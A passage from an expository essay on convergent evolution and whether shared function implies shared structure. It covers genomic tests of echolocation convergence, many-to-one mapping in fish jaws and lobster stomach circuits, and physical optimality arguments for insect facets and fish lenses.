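Laboratory tests provide better evidence for prestin. Liu and colleagues (2014) examined how the shared substitutions affect the protein. Such tests have shown that changing prestin's amino acids to those of echolocators alters its function in a way that fits echolocation. In *A novel unbiased test for molecular convergent evolution* (2017), Marcovitz, Turakhia and colleagues describe one of these substitutions, from asparagine to threonine at the seventh site, as essential for a response to voltage that only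 echolocators have. These tests measure how the protein behaves, not how well a living bat or dolphin finds its prey.

### Scoring genes against a false tree

If prestin converged, other proteins might have too. Parker, Tsagkogeorga and colleagues (2013), in *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals*, looked for convergence in 2,326 genes from 22 mammals, including four bats whose genomes they had newly sequenced. They compared the accepted phylogeny with two deliberately false ones. The first grouped all the echolocating bats together, and the second added the dolphin to that group.

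For every site, they calculated the likelihood of each tree, which is the probability that evolution along that tree would produce the amino acids found in living species. They then took the difference between the logarithms:

$$\Delta = \ln L_{\text{true}} - \ln L_{\text{false}}.$$

A negative $\Delta$ favours the false tree. At a site with a $\Delta$ of −0.7, for example, the false tree makes the observed amino acids about twice as probable, since $e^{0.7} \approx 2$. Each gene's score was the average $\Delta$ over its sites.

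On average, 824 genes favoured the tree that united the bats, and 392 favoured the one that grouped the dolphin with them. Prestin ranked 22nd out of 2,326 genes in its support for the bat–dolphin tree. The 21 genes linked to hearing or deafness also supported that tree more strongly than randomly chosen genes did, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Parker and colleagues concluded that convergence was widespread and commonly driven by natural selection.

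Critics immediately objected, with one complaint quoted in Science News' *Many genes in dolphins and bats evolved in the same way* being that the methods were "fundamentally incapable" of distinguishing genes that evolved for echolocation from genes that had changed without any noticeable effect. The 392 genes are about 17 per cent of the total, but that figure means little without knowing how many genes would support some other false tree.

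Zou and Zhang made this comparison in 2015 by grouping the echolocating bats with the cow, which does not echolocate, instead of the dolphin. They got the same distribution of scores, so most of the apparent convergence must have had a source other than echolocation. They also found no stronger signal in hearing-related proteins.

Thomas and Hahn (2015), in *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data*, also found that a gene's score can favour a false tree even if no two echolocators have acquired the same amino acid, because substitutions elsewhere in the tree affect the likelihoods. Parker and colleagues had singled out the 117 genes that most favoured the bat–dolphin tree. When Thomas and Hahn reconstructed the ancestral sequences of these genes from the original data, they found convergent substitutions between the dolphin and one of the two main groups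 of bats in only 11 genes, between the dolphin and the other group in two, and in all the echolocating lineages in none.

### Counting convergent and divergent substitutions

Thomas and Hahn replaced the scores with a direct count. They compared 6,400 genes in nine mammals and looked for sites that had changed in both species of a pair. A substitution was convergent if both species had changed to the same amino acid and divergent if they had changed to different ones.

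The number of divergent substitutions indicates how many opportunities there were for a chance match. A pair of species whose proteins have changed a lot will have more convergent and more divergent substitutions. Thomas and Hahn plotted the two counts against each other for every pair and found a strong correlation ($R^2 = 0.88$). The microbat and the dolphin had no more convergent substitutions than this relationship predicted.

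They also compared the microbat with the cow, the dolphin's closest relative in the sample. The microbat's lineage has been separate from the cow's for as long as it has been from the dolphin's.

| | Microbat and dolphin | Microbat and cow |
|---|---|---|
| Genes with convergent substitutions | 1,372 | 1,951 |
| Those with signs of positive selection in both species | 91 (6.6%) | 157 (8.0%) |
| Sensory genes with convergent substitutions | 22 | 22 |

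The two lists shared 738 genes, more than half of the bat–dolphin total. These shared genes may simply change quickly. Only 14 genes had convergent substitutions in the microbat and dolphin but in no other pair, and none had a known role in the senses.

The equal numbers of sensory genes are not directly comparable, because the cow's list is longer. Thomas and Hahn used the 105 sensory genes that Parker and colleagues had chosen, which are about 1.6 per cent of the 6,400. If convergent substitutions were spread evenly over genes, the expected number of sensory genes would be about 22.5 for the dolphin and 32 for the cow. The dolphin's total is almost exactly the number expected by chance, while the cow's is rather low. Because the numbers are so small, the difference between the two pairs is weak evidence for any conclusion.

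### Why a pair of real species is a better null model

A simulation can estimate chance convergence only if it reproduces the limits on how real proteins change. Suppose two lineages start with the same amino acid at a site, and each changes once. If the protein works equally well with any of $k$ amino acids there, the probability that both lineages change to the same one is

$$\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

If two lineages start with the same amino acid at a site and each replaces it at random, the chance that they end up with the same replacement is about 5 per cent when all 20 amino acids are available, but 50 per cent when only three are. A simulation that allows all 20 at a site where only three work will therefore predict far too few chance matches, and the real proteins will seem to have converged. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* notes that researchers revised an early test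 of protein convergence to account for such differences between sites. More elaborate simulations also account for them, but still depend on estimates of which amino acids each site will tolerate.

The comparison between the microbat and the cow uses real proteins, so it includes whatever limits those proteins have, along with many of the same errors in sequencing and in matching up sites between species. Parker and colleagues did use simulations and 100 random false trees, and wrote that neutral processes (changes that selection neither favours nor opposes) could not explain their results. But Thomas and Hahn could find no clear comparison between the real and simulated scores in the paper's supplementary material. Parker and colleagues' simulations, like the Brownian simulations used for body shape, are also only as good as their assumptions.

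Cows and bats are an imperfect control pair because they may share some adaptations, in which case selection caused some of their convergence. The cow's lineage may also have evolved faster than the dolphin's, so Thomas and Hahn looked at divergent substitutions as well as the raw number of convergent ones.

The larger problem is that a count over the whole genome can miss a small effect. If genes acquired convergent substitutions independently and at random, a total of 1,372 would typically vary by about $\sqrt{1372} \approx 37$. Twenty genes that had converged because of echolocation would be too few to distinguish from that variation. Thomas and Hahn accept that they may have lacked the statistical power to detect convergence in a few genes. Their result counts against Parker and colleagues' claim that convergence was widespread, but doesn't conflict with the laboratory evidence on prestin.

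### Looking at where the changes occur

Marcovitz and colleagues considered the number of convergent substitutions separately from their location. They examined nearly three million sites that are highly conserved among mammals, meaning they have hardly changed. A substitution at such a site is more likely to affect how the protein works. Echolocating bats and toothed whales had 770 convergent substitutions in 656 genes. When they replaced one or both groups with relatives that do not echolocate, they found between 701 and 770 convergent substitutions, which confirmed that echolocators have no overall excess of them.

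But the substitutions were concentrated in particular genes. The researchers tested 4,300 categories of genes, each defined by what goes wrong in an animal when one of the genes is damaged. The strongest excess of convergent substitutions was in the category for degeneration of the cochlear ganglion, the nerve cells that carry signals from the cochlea to the brain. This category contained 25 of the substitutions, in 18 genes. The p-value was 0.0024 after correction for the number of categories tested. None of the control pairs had a significant excess in any category.

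Another possible explanation was that the genes had become less important and were free to change. Marcovitz and colleagues saw this in three mammals that live underground and have little use for sight. These mammals' vision genes had many convergent substitutions, but the evidence for an excess of divergent ones was even stronger, as expected if selection no longer preserved the sequence. The echolocators' cochlear genes had no excess of divergent substitutions, so loss of function is an unlikely explanation.

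Other researchers got different results. Allard and Kumar describe a search of conserved sites that found excess convergence in genes for fast-twitch muscle but none in hearing genes. *Evolutionary Basis of High-Frequency Hearing in the Cochleae of Echolocators* reports a stronger overall signal in echolocators than in equally distant controls, but also no excess in hearing genes. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of sites. Restricting a search to conserved sites removes much of the background but can exclude about 90 per cent of the data.

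### Newer methods

Allard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast reveals the shared genetic basis*, included control species in the search itself. They paired the microbat with a fruit bat and the dolphin with a sheep, then trained a statistical model to distinguish the echolocators from the others by their amino acids. An amino acid that the dolphin shares with the sheep because of common ancestry doesn't help the model distinguish them, so the pairing removes much of the similarity due to descent. Training also penalizes the model for each site and each protein it uses, which forces it to rely on only a few and is why the method is called "sparse learning".

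The researchers applied the method to 14,509 proteins and repeated it with other suitable species. Prestin and several other proteins with known roles in hearing were among the highest-ranked. The top 100 contained far more genes for the perception of sound than chance would predict, with a corrected p-value below 0.0001, compared with 0.049 for the best earlier result in that category. The excess disappeared when the researchers reversed the labels in one pair, so that the dolphin and a fruit bat supposedly shared a trait, and also when they used only DNA changes that leave the protein unaltered.

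The same method worked well on C4 photosynthesis, an efficient way of capturing carbon that has evolved many times in grasses. A model trained on six pairs of grasses correctly identified 36 of 37 other C4 species and all 15 species without the trait. Echolocation can't be tested this way, because the data contain only two independent pairs to train on and no third origin to predict. With four species, a single site can separate the echolocators from the others perfectly, and many sites will do so by chance. The evidence therefore comes from the kinds of genes near the top of the list, and the researchers call this evidence arguably circumstantial.

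CSUBST, another recent method, estimates the background within the same genes. Some DNA changes, called synonymous, leave the amino acid as it was, so selection on the protein largely ignores them. Others are non-synonymous and do change it. The method calculates the ratio

$$\omega_C = \frac{\text{rate of non-synonymous convergence}}{\text{rate of synonymous convergence}}.$$

A high value suggests that selection on the protein caused some of the convergence. According to Allard and Kumar, CSUBST has worked best on small sets of candidate genes, because searching whole genomes of many species takes a lot of computing power.

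All these methods detect changes at individual sites, but two proteins may become alike in function through different substitutions. *Language models reveal a complex sequence basis for adaptive convergent evolution* introduces a test called ACEP for such cases. ACEP uses a protein language model, which is a neural network trained on millions of protein sequences. The model turns each sequence into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects some of the protein's structure and chemistry. ACEP then tests whether the embeddings of two lineages are closer together than those of proteins simulated to evolve without selection.

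ACEP identified prestin, and in bats and toothed whales it found an excess of genes for sensory perception in general, but not for hearing in particular. In one protein, the signal remained after the researchers masked the sites already known to have converged, so the embeddings seem to capture information that counting substitutions misses. Because ACEP relies on simulation for its null model, a control pair is important here too. The control pair, bats and cattle-like mammals, showed no excess of sensory genes.

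None of these methods can identify with confidence which of the other genes on their lists changed because of echolocation. Allard and Kumar, who helped develop the sparse-learning method, know of few if any independent comparisons of the available tools. Such a comparison would need a complex trait whose genetic basis is fully known, and echolocation is not one. Dong, Wang and Qu (2024), in *WGCCRR*, call experiments the gold standard for deciding whether a substitution matters, but researchers have tested only a few of the candidates this way.

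### The levels at which echolocation has converged

Bats and toothed whales both locate objects by timing echoes, but most bats produce the sound with the larynx, while toothed whales use structures in their nasal passages. Both inherited the cochlea and prestin, a protein that amplifies sound, from early mammals. The evidence for convergence is strongest at certain sites in prestin and weaker in a wider set of hearing genes. There is no good evidence of it across the whole genome.

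Changes in when and where genes are active could also have converged, but comparisons of amino acids can't detect this. The two kinds of convergence, in gene activity and in amino acids, seem to coincide rarely. Allard and Kumar cite a search of more than 16,000 groups of related genes in vertebrates that found both in only 33 cases. The search covered thousands of pairs of lineages and didn't focus on a particular trait.

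Prestin may have converged at individual sites because it has to perform so precisely. Allard and Kumar hypothesize that the more finely tuned a protein must be, the fewer sequences will work. Differences among echolocators limit this explanation. Horseshoe bats give long calls at a constant frequency and adjust their pitch to compensate for their own movement. Parnell's moustached bat evolved the same technique separately, but Jones and colleagues report that its prestin mostly resembles that of its close relatives, which do not use the technique. The technique therefore does not require the horseshoe bats' version of prestin.

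Animals with simpler echolocation have only some of the same changes. *Convergence in hearing-related genes between echolocating birds and mammals* concludes that most of the proteins implicated in echolocation in specialised mammals may have played no part in birds or in the tongue-clicking bat *Rousettus*. *Rousettus* does share a change with other echolocators at a site in the protein prestin that affects how hair cells move. Oilbirds, which echolocate in caves, and many bats have changes at the same site in TMC1, part of the channel that turns movement into a signal.

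Prestin's changes may also be adaptations to high-pitched sound rather than to echolocation itself. Bats and whales that call at higher frequencies tend to have more changes in the protein, even after correction for how closely they are related. But hearing ultrasound does not require the particular substitutions that bats and toothed whales share, because mice hear it well without them. Dong and colleagues' software lists only changes that are absent from a set of comparison species, and it recovered all the known convergent sites in prestin when that set included the mouse.

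## Checking how many structures could do the same job

Mice show that more than one version of prestin can support ultrasonic hearing. Biologists use the term many-to-one mapping when many different structures give the same performance, an idea close to multiple realizability in philosophy. In such cases, a shared task does not imply a shared structure. Selection for a certain performance does not favor one structure over another if both deliver it, so lineages with the same task may end up with either.

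A simple lever shows how common this must be. The force at the tip of a jaw is

$$F_{\text{out}} = F_{\text{in}} \times \frac{L_{\text{in}}}{L_{\text{out}}},$$

where $F_{\text{in}}$ is the pull of the muscle, and $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ are the distances from the joint to the muscle and to the tip. Wainwright (2007), in *Functional Versus Morphological Diversity in Macroevolution*, points out that a muscle force of 8 with a lever ratio of 0.5 gives the same bite as a force of 4 with a ratio of 1. He argues that any property that depends on three or more parts behaves like this, and that most properties that matter to an animal depend on at least three.

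### Four bars in a fish's jaw

Wainwright and his colleagues worked out the consequences for wrasses, a large family of fish. When a wrasse drops its lower jaw, its upper jaw slides forward. The mechanism is a four-bar linkage, a closed loop of four rigid bars with a hinge at each corner. The bars are a fixed part of the skull, the lower jaw, the maxilla (a bone of the upper jaw) and the nasal bone, which connects the maxilla to the skull.

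The usual measure of such a jaw is its kinematic transmission, or KT:

$$KT = \frac{\text{degrees the maxilla turns}}{\text{degrees the lower jaw turns}}.$$

A high KT gives more movement and a low one more force. *Strong biomechanical relationships bias the tempo and mode of morphological evolution* (Muñoz, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reports that fish that chase elusive prey tend to have a high KT, while those that scrape algae off hard surfaces tend to have a low one.

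To calculate it, give the fixed bar a length of 1, and call the lengths of the lower jaw, maxilla and nasal bone $b$, $m$ and $n$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the lower jaw and the fixed bar, and $e$ the distance from the maxilla's joint with the lower jaw to the nasal bone's joint with the skull. Then the maxilla's angle to the fixed bar, $\varphi$, follows from

$$e^2 = 1 + b^2 - 2b\cos\theta, \qquad \varphi = \arccos\frac{e^2+m^2-n^2}{2em} - \arcsin\frac{b\sin\theta}{e}.$$

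Hulsey, Alfaro and colleagues (2019), in *Pleiotropic jaw morphology links the evolution of mechanical modularity*, start with the lower jaw at 15 degrees and open it by 30. The same movement in three invented jaws gives these results:

| Jaw | Lower jaw | Maxilla | Nasal bone | Maxilla turns | KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 24° | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 24° | 0.80 |
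| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 30° | 1.00 |

Jaws A and B have the same KT, although A's lower jaw is twice as long as B's. Jaw C differs from A only in its maxilla, and its KT is a quarter higher. Requiring a KT of 0.8 therefore rules out some jaws, but it gives only one equation in three unknown lengths, so its solutions form a surface.

Alfaro, Bolnick and Wainwright (2004), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Complex Biomechanical Systems*, simulated the evolution of these jaws and found that selection for the same function did not necessarily produce the same form. Wainwright, Alfaro and colleagues (2005), in *Many-to-One Mapping of Form to Function*, report that populations with three different starting shapes evolved towards the same KT, but their jaws became alike only if they had started out similar. In simulated groups of 500 species, the diversity of jaw shapes explained only a quarter of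 the variation in mechanical diversity. A follow-up, *Evolutionary consequences of many-to-one mapping of jaw morphology to mechanics* (2005), suggests that such redundancy can promote the evolution of diverse forms.

These results make a match between close relatives even weaker evidence that a structure is necessary, because the simulated jaws converged in form only where similar starting points could explain it. But they make a match between distant relatives more informative, because lineages that start far apart would seldom reach the same part of a large surface by chance.

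Two cichlid fish from Lake Malawi seem to have evolved different jaw structures that do the same job. *Protomelas taeniolatus* and a *Maylandia* known as "Maleri Blue" belong to different branches of the lake's cichlids, and both graze algae from rocks. On the older C1 measure, Hulsey and colleagues found scores of 0.97 for the distance and angle of jaw protrusion, 0.95 for the mechanics of the jaw's four-bar linkage, and only 0.40 for the lengths of the bars, which was not significant. Three of the bars are relatively much longer in *Protomelas*.

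The two high scores should be discounted somewhat. The researchers chose "Maleri Blue" because its jaw movement most closely matched that of *Protomelas*, and then tested whether the movements were alike. The mechanics score also combines KT with an angle in degrees, apparently without putting them on a common scale, so KT hardly affects it. The KTs differ, at 0.68 and 0.78. The fish are much more alike in the angle of the nasal bone and in the angle at which the jaws protrude, which is 51 degrees in both.

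Some biologists have objected that many jaws might have the same KT only because KT is a ratio. Martinez and Wainwright, in *Extending the Geometric Approach for Studying Biomechanical Motions*, respond with a measure that is a sum, the total change in the linkage's shape as the mouth opens. Different jaws can also have the same value of this sum.

This doesn't settle whether KT is what a fish needs from its jaw. Two jaws with equal KT do the job equally well only if none of their other differences affect how well they work. *Form and function of damselfish skulls* also reports different jaws with the same KT, but finds no significant relationship between KT and diet in damselfish.

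### Twenty million stomach circuits

Nerve circuits have many more parameters than jaws. In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the muscles of the stomach. In one of its patterns, the pyloric rhythm, three types of neuron fire in bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal must set the properties of these neurons and their connections to produce this rhythm.

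They built a simplified circuit with a pacemaker cell and two followers, called LP and PY. They had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, and gave each of the seven connections, or synapses, five or six possible strengths. The strengths ran from zero to 100 nanosiemens, enough to hold the receiving cell near a fixed voltage. They then simulated every combination:

$$5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000 \text{ circuits}.$$

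About 20 per cent of the circuits (4,047,375) produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers took recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. All 15 features fell within the lobsters' range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

These successful circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum, so the model can work without any one of the six. The seventh, from LP to PY, is weak in real animals and was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits.

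Nearly 98 per cent of the circuits still failed the stricter test. A synapse can have almost any strength only if other parts of the circuit compensate. All 20 million circuits had the same three types of cell, so the result refutes the claim that the rhythm requires particular synapse strengths, but not the claim that it requires this general type of circuit.

A collection of working models shows what could work, but animals might use only a small part of it. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues examined this question using their own experiments and models in *Models wagging the dog*. There is some evidence that real animals vary. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the ion channels of the same neuron, the pores that carry current through its membrane, differed severalfold between animals. Later work suggests that some properties can vary more freely than others. *Rhythmic circuit function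 is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* started from 100 models with similar rhythms but different parameters, and found that the rhythm survived changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own channels.

### Long intestines in fish of many shapes

A task may restrict one part of an animal and leave the rest free. *There may be many ways to be an herbivorous fish* examines this in grunters and their relatives. Several marine and freshwater lineages in this group have separately evolved to eat plants. Plants are hard to digest, so a plant-eater might need a longer intestine, and perhaps a deeper or larger body to hold it.

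The researchers compared body shape, body size and intestine length, and ran several tests of convergence. For body shape, six groups of plant-eaters had a $C_{t1}$ of −0.056, so they had not grown more alike. The search.conv method gave an average angle of about 83 degrees between their shapes, close to the 90 degrees expected if they differed from the average in unrelated ways. The angle was significantly smaller than expected by chance (p = 0.008), but not after correcting for how long the lineages had been separate (p = 1.00).

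Those two methods need several measurements per species, so the researchers could not use them to test intestine length. They instead used a program that, like SURFACE, looks for shared peaks without using data on what the fish eat. It found 14 shifts in intestine length, 13 of them towards peaks that more than one lineage had reached. This was significantly more convergence than in 99 simulations under each of two null models. Under a stricter setting, some marine and freshwater plant-eaters still shared a peak for long intestines. The program found little convergence in body shape or size, and none that matched diet.

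Diet was still significantly correlated with body shape. Its correlation with intestine length was stronger, but not significantly so (p = 0.17). Eating plants may influence a fish's shape without favouring any single shape. Plant-eaters also vary in size. Some grow longer than 60 centimetres, while *Syncomistes*, with one of the longest intestines in the group, stays under 13.

Even the evidence on intestines doesn't show that eating plants requires an intestine of a particular length. In several of the plant-eating genera, the intestine is at least five times as long as the body. In *Helotes*, which also specialises in plants, it can be only about 1.5 times as long as the body, while in closely related carnivores it is no longer than the body. Other fish may compensate with different enzymes, fermentation or more absorbent gut walls, though the researchers did not test this. All these fish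 also inherited the same basic gut, so they are not very independent cases. The evidence does fit the claim that grunter lineages that switch to plants usually evolve longer intestines than their ancestors had.

### What shrinks the set of workable structures

A defender of structural necessity can reply that one measure of performance is too easy a test, because real organs have several jobs and each one narrows the range of structures that work. If three lengths can vary, requiring a particular KT leaves a surface of possible jaws. A second requirement, such as how far the nasal bone must turn, generally reduces the surface to a curve, and a third reduces the curve to isolated points. Wainwright and colleagues found several wrasse species with a KT of 0.8 whose nasal bones move differently, so some wrasses seem to use the freedom that a fixed KT leaves.

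If a structure has $n$ adjustable parameters and must meet $k$ independent demands, the settings that work generally form a set with $n-k$ dimensions. The reply therefore works best for structures with few parameters and many jobs. The stomach circuit has 31 parameters in the version used by *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, so it might take about 31 demands to fix them all. But the real circuit also has more than one job, since chemical signals make it produce many different rhythms. Prinz and colleagues accept that requiring a model to produce these rhythms too could rule out many of their circuits.

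The resources a structure requires can narrow the choice further. If two jaws work equally well but one takes less bone to build, selection may favour the one that needs less. A higher standard of performance can also narrow the choice. *Ubiquity of many-to-one mapping in functional traits* reports that far fewer structures reach extreme values of a property than moderate ones. Similarly, six combinations of two dice add up to 7, but only one adds up to 12. It is therefore more plausible that a structure is necessary for doing a task extremely well than that it is necessary for doing the task at all.

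Requiring a more precise result can leave the range of possible structures almost as wide. If a jaw's KT must be between 0.79 and 0.81 instead of between 0.7 and 0.9, the layer of solutions becomes thinner but can extend almost as far. Prinz and colleagues picked three successful circuits and looked for others within 10 per cent of each on all 15 features. They found between 207 and 633 matches for each, and most synapses still varied over the whole range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for model circuits with closely matched timing, in which seven of 15 parameters still covered more than 94 per cent of their permitted range.

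Strong demands seem to produce convergence in some animals. *Rare ecomorphological convergence on a complex adaptive landscape* (Zelditch, 2017) cites damselfish and desert lizards, whose way of life and body mechanics are both thought to restrict their form, but suggests that this combination may be very rare.

Lineages can also change in the same way even when many alternatives would work. In 101 species of wrasse, Muñoz and colleagues identified three major shifts in kinematic transmission (KT). Each involved the lower jaw, the maxilla or both. None involved the nasal bone, which has little influence on KT in these fish.

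### Sampling structures and plotting performance

Researchers can test a claim of necessity by generating structures themselves instead of waiting for evolution to supply them:

1. Describe the structure with a set of adjustable parameters, and decide what counts as doing the job.
2. Sample the parameters widely, including values that no known animal has.
3. Simulate or build each structure and measure its performance.
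4. Plot performance across the space of structures, and see what the successful ones have in common.
5. Add other demands one at a time and see how many structures remain.
6. Mark where real species fall.

Martinez and Wainwright did much of this for cichlids from Madagascar. They measured the jaws of 30 species, generated 1,200 linkages covering the same range of shapes, and calculated how each would move. On their plots, contour lines connect jaws that have different shapes but perform equally. One subfamily of cichlids varies mostly along the contours for total movement, so its jaws differ in shape but not much in how far they move. The other subfamily varies across the contours, so its jaws also differ in how far they move. When the researchers extended the plot beyond the shapes of real fish, they reached a region where the jaw could not open by the full 30 degrees, so no animal that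 needs that movement could use those linkages.

If every successful structure shares a feature, as nearly all the stomach circuits share a weak synapse from LP to PY, that feature may be necessary. If the successful structures have little in common, the task doesn't force a structure at that level of detail. If many structures work but real species use only a narrow range of them, the cause may be ancestry or a demand that the researchers left out.

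Testing every combination of parameters soon becomes impossible, because five values for each of 31 parameters would give about $5 \times 10^{21}$ circuits. *Training deep neural density estimators* instead uses an artificial neural network to estimate which combinations are consistent with recordings from a crab.

A search can cover only the designs that its parameters describe. All of Martinez and Wainwright's linkages have four bars, so a search among them could not reveal a jaw that works in some other way. Failing to find an alternative shows only that the structure is necessary among the designs sampled.

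## Predicting the structure from physical limits

The laws of physics apply to every possible design, including working designs that a search through samples might miss. For example, light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, so a tiny lens blurs its image whatever it is made of and whichever animal has it. A biologist who can calculate from such limits what a structure must be like has evidence that the task requires it, and this evidence does not depend on counting how often the structure evolved.

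A calculation also fixes which feature has to match, so a researcher can't choose a feature afterwards because it happens to be alike. The prediction's error can also be measured. Suppose that, for all anyone knew, the lenses in an insect's eye could be anywhere from a thousandth of a millimetre to a millimetre wide, with each tenfold range equally likely. A prediction would come within a factor of 1.5 of the true width by luck about 12 per cent of the time. Luck becomes a poor explanation if the same formula works for several eyes of different sizes.

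The calculation can come after the first measurement, as long as biologists do not use the measurements to adjust the answer. They usually know roughly what an organ looks like before they try to derive its structure.

### What an optimality model needs

An optimality model finds the best design given an objective (what counts as doing well), a set of constraints, and a set of alternatives. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, sets out all three for nerve cells that recode signals from the eye. The objective is to remove redundancy, and the main constraint is to lose no information. He restricts the alternatives because real neurons may be unable to compute an arbitrary function. For the retina, he considers only weighted sums of the inputs, since that is roughly what a retina computes.

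The result is the best design only relative to these choices, and a mistake in any of them can make the prediction wrong. This is also true of the models theorists have used to predict the spacing of grid cells and the wiring of direction circuits.

### How wide should an insect's facets be?

Most insects that are active by day have apposition compound eyes, which consist of many small units. Each unit has its own lens, or facet, and contributes one point to the picture. In 1952 the physiologist Horace Barlow worked out how facet size should depend on eye size. *The design of compound eyes* (1991) describes how odd his approach seemed at the time. Barlow had written, "Imagine the problems concerned in designing an eye for an insect", when most physiologists were content to find out what an organ did.

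Take an eye of radius $R$ with facets of diameter $D$, and light of wavelength $\lambda$. The objective is to see the finest possible detail, the radius is fixed, and the alternatives are different values of $D$. Two angles, both in radians, limit the detail:

$$\text{blur} \approx \frac{\lambda}{D}, \qquad \text{spacing} = \frac{D}{R}.$$

The blur comes from diffraction, the spreading of light at a small opening. The spacing is the angle between the directions in which neighbouring facets point. Narrower facets give a finer grid of points but blur each one more. The sum of the squares of the two angles is smallest when they are equal, which gives

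$$D = \sqrt{\lambda R}.$$

For green light (wavelength 0.5 micrometres) and an eye of radius 1 millimetre, $D$ is about 22 micrometres and both angles are about 1.3 degrees. A stricter rule, which places two facets within each blur width, gives about 16 micrometres. So the physics determines the approximate size and how it changes with the radius, but the exact number depends on how one defines "detail".

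Heras and Laughlin collected published measurements of facets and the angles between them in *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*. Dividing a facet's diameter by the angle gives the local radius of the eye. The formula then predicts a facet diameter from that radius. The local radius can be larger than the eye because some insects' eyes have a flattened region that gives them sharper sight.

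| Eye region | Angle between facets | Local radius | Predicted diameter | Measured diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, average | 5° | 0.19 mm | 10 µm | 16.5 µm |
| Honeybee worker, sharpest region | 1.6° | 0.9 mm | 21 µm | 25 µm |
| Male blowfly, sharpest region | 1.07° | 2.0 mm | 31 µm | 37 µm |
| Praying mantis, sharpest region | 0.64° | 4.3 mm | 46 µm | 47.5 µm |
| Dragonfly, sharpest region | 0.35° | 11.6 mm | 76 µm | 71 µm |
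| Robber fly, sharpest region | 0.28° | 15.3 mm | 88 µm | 75 µm |

The formula predicts the facet diameter to within 20% of the measured value in every row except the fruit fly's. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the radius was calculated from the facet. A fairer test is to multiply the diameter by the angle in radians, which should give the wavelength, 0.5 micrometres. The results range from 0.37 for the robber fly to 1.44 for the fruit fly. The formula also tends to fit worse in regions of the eye with less acute vision. At the edge of a male housefly's eye, for instance, the facets are 20 micrometres wide, but the formula predicts 13.

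### Why sharp sight rules out a compound eye

The same formula shows what a compound eye would need in order to see as well as a person. People can make out details of about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. If $\alpha$ is that angle in radians, the blur and the spacing must both equal $\alpha$, so

$$D = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha} \approx 1.7 \text{ mm}, \qquad R = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha^2} \approx 5.9 \text{ m}.$$

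A compound eye that could resolve one arcminute in every direction would be almost 12 metres across. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* reproduces a well-known drawing by the biologist Kuno Kirschfeld of a person with compound eyes only a metre across, each with a million facets. These eyes are presumably smaller because people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze.

In a camera eye, all the receptors share one lens, so a single opening about 1.7 millimetres wide is enough to limit blur to an arcminute. The angular spacing of the receptors depends on the distance between them divided by the focal length. Receptors 2 micrometres apart would need a focal length of about 7 millimetres to be spaced one arcminute apart, which fits inside an eye the size of a cherry.

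Jumping spiders show how much this matters for a small animal. Land and Fernald (1992) report in *The Evolution of Eyes* that the receptors of *Portia*, a spider about a centimetre long, are only 2.5 arcminutes apart. By the formula, a compound eye that sharp would have a radius of almost a metre.

An animal of ordinary size that needs such sharp sight therefore can't use an apposition eye. This is a much stronger result than a list of animals with camera eyes, because it would hold even if only one lineage had evolved sharp sight. But it doesn't prove that a lens is the only alternative. Land and Fernald count ten optically distinct ways that animals form images. Scallops, for example, have single-chambered eyes that form the image with a curved mirror.

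### The lenses of fish and squid

Physics also predicts something about the inside of a lens. A person's cornea does most of the focusing, but a cornea hardly bends light underwater because the liquids on both sides of it are so similar. An aquatic animal with a camera eye therefore usually relies on a ball-shaped lens. If the ball is uniform, its focal length $f$, measured from the centre, depends on its radius $r$ and on $m$, its refractive index divided by that of the surrounding water:

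$$\frac{f}{r} = \frac{m}{2(m-1)}.$$

The refractive index measures how strongly a material slows light. It is about 1.33 for water and about 1.52 for the densest part of a fish's lens, so a uniform lens of that material would have a focal length of 4 radii. In 1877 Ludwig Matthiessen found that real fish lenses have a focal length of about 2.5 radii, a value now called Matthiessen's ratio. A uniform lens would need an index of 1.66 for that focal length, which Land and Fernald call unattainable.

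Fish solve this problem with a lens that is densest at the centre and gradually less dense towards the edge. Light bends throughout the lens as well as at its surfaces, which shortens the focal length and makes the image about two and a half times as bright. With the right gradient, the lens also avoids spherical aberration, the fault that makes a uniform ball focus light from its edge and its centre at different distances.

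Land and Fernald use focal length to identify this kind of lens. By that test, it has evolved at least eight times, in fish, cephalopods, at least four groups of snails and their relatives, a family of marine worms and a small crustacean. They knew of no large aquatic eye with a uniform lens, and concluded that natural selection always arrives at the "one right way" to make a lens for such an eye.

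Matthiessen saw the gradient and proposed an approximately correct formula for it, but physicists worked out the exact form only in the 1940s and 1950s. Their solution is still good evidence because they derived it from the optics of a sphere, not from fish. It also depends on a biological limit, however, since the ratio would be different if animals could build a lens from a much denser material.

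The derivation also suggests that several similarities between fish and squid eyes shouldn't be counted as separate coincidences, because they mostly follow from having a large, sharp camera eye underwater. Land and Fernald point out that the ratio largely determines the proportions of the whole eye. A sharp image needs muscles to hold it steady, and a large eye needs a way to adjust its focus.

Lenses other than a ball with a graded refractive index can also work. Males of *Pontella*, a small crustacean, have three lenses in a row. The first has a parabolic surface, which calculations suggest can correct the spherical aberration of the other two. The physical argument therefore covers only a single ball-shaped lens made of biological material, which needs a gradient to form a bright, sharp image in water.

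### Counting photons

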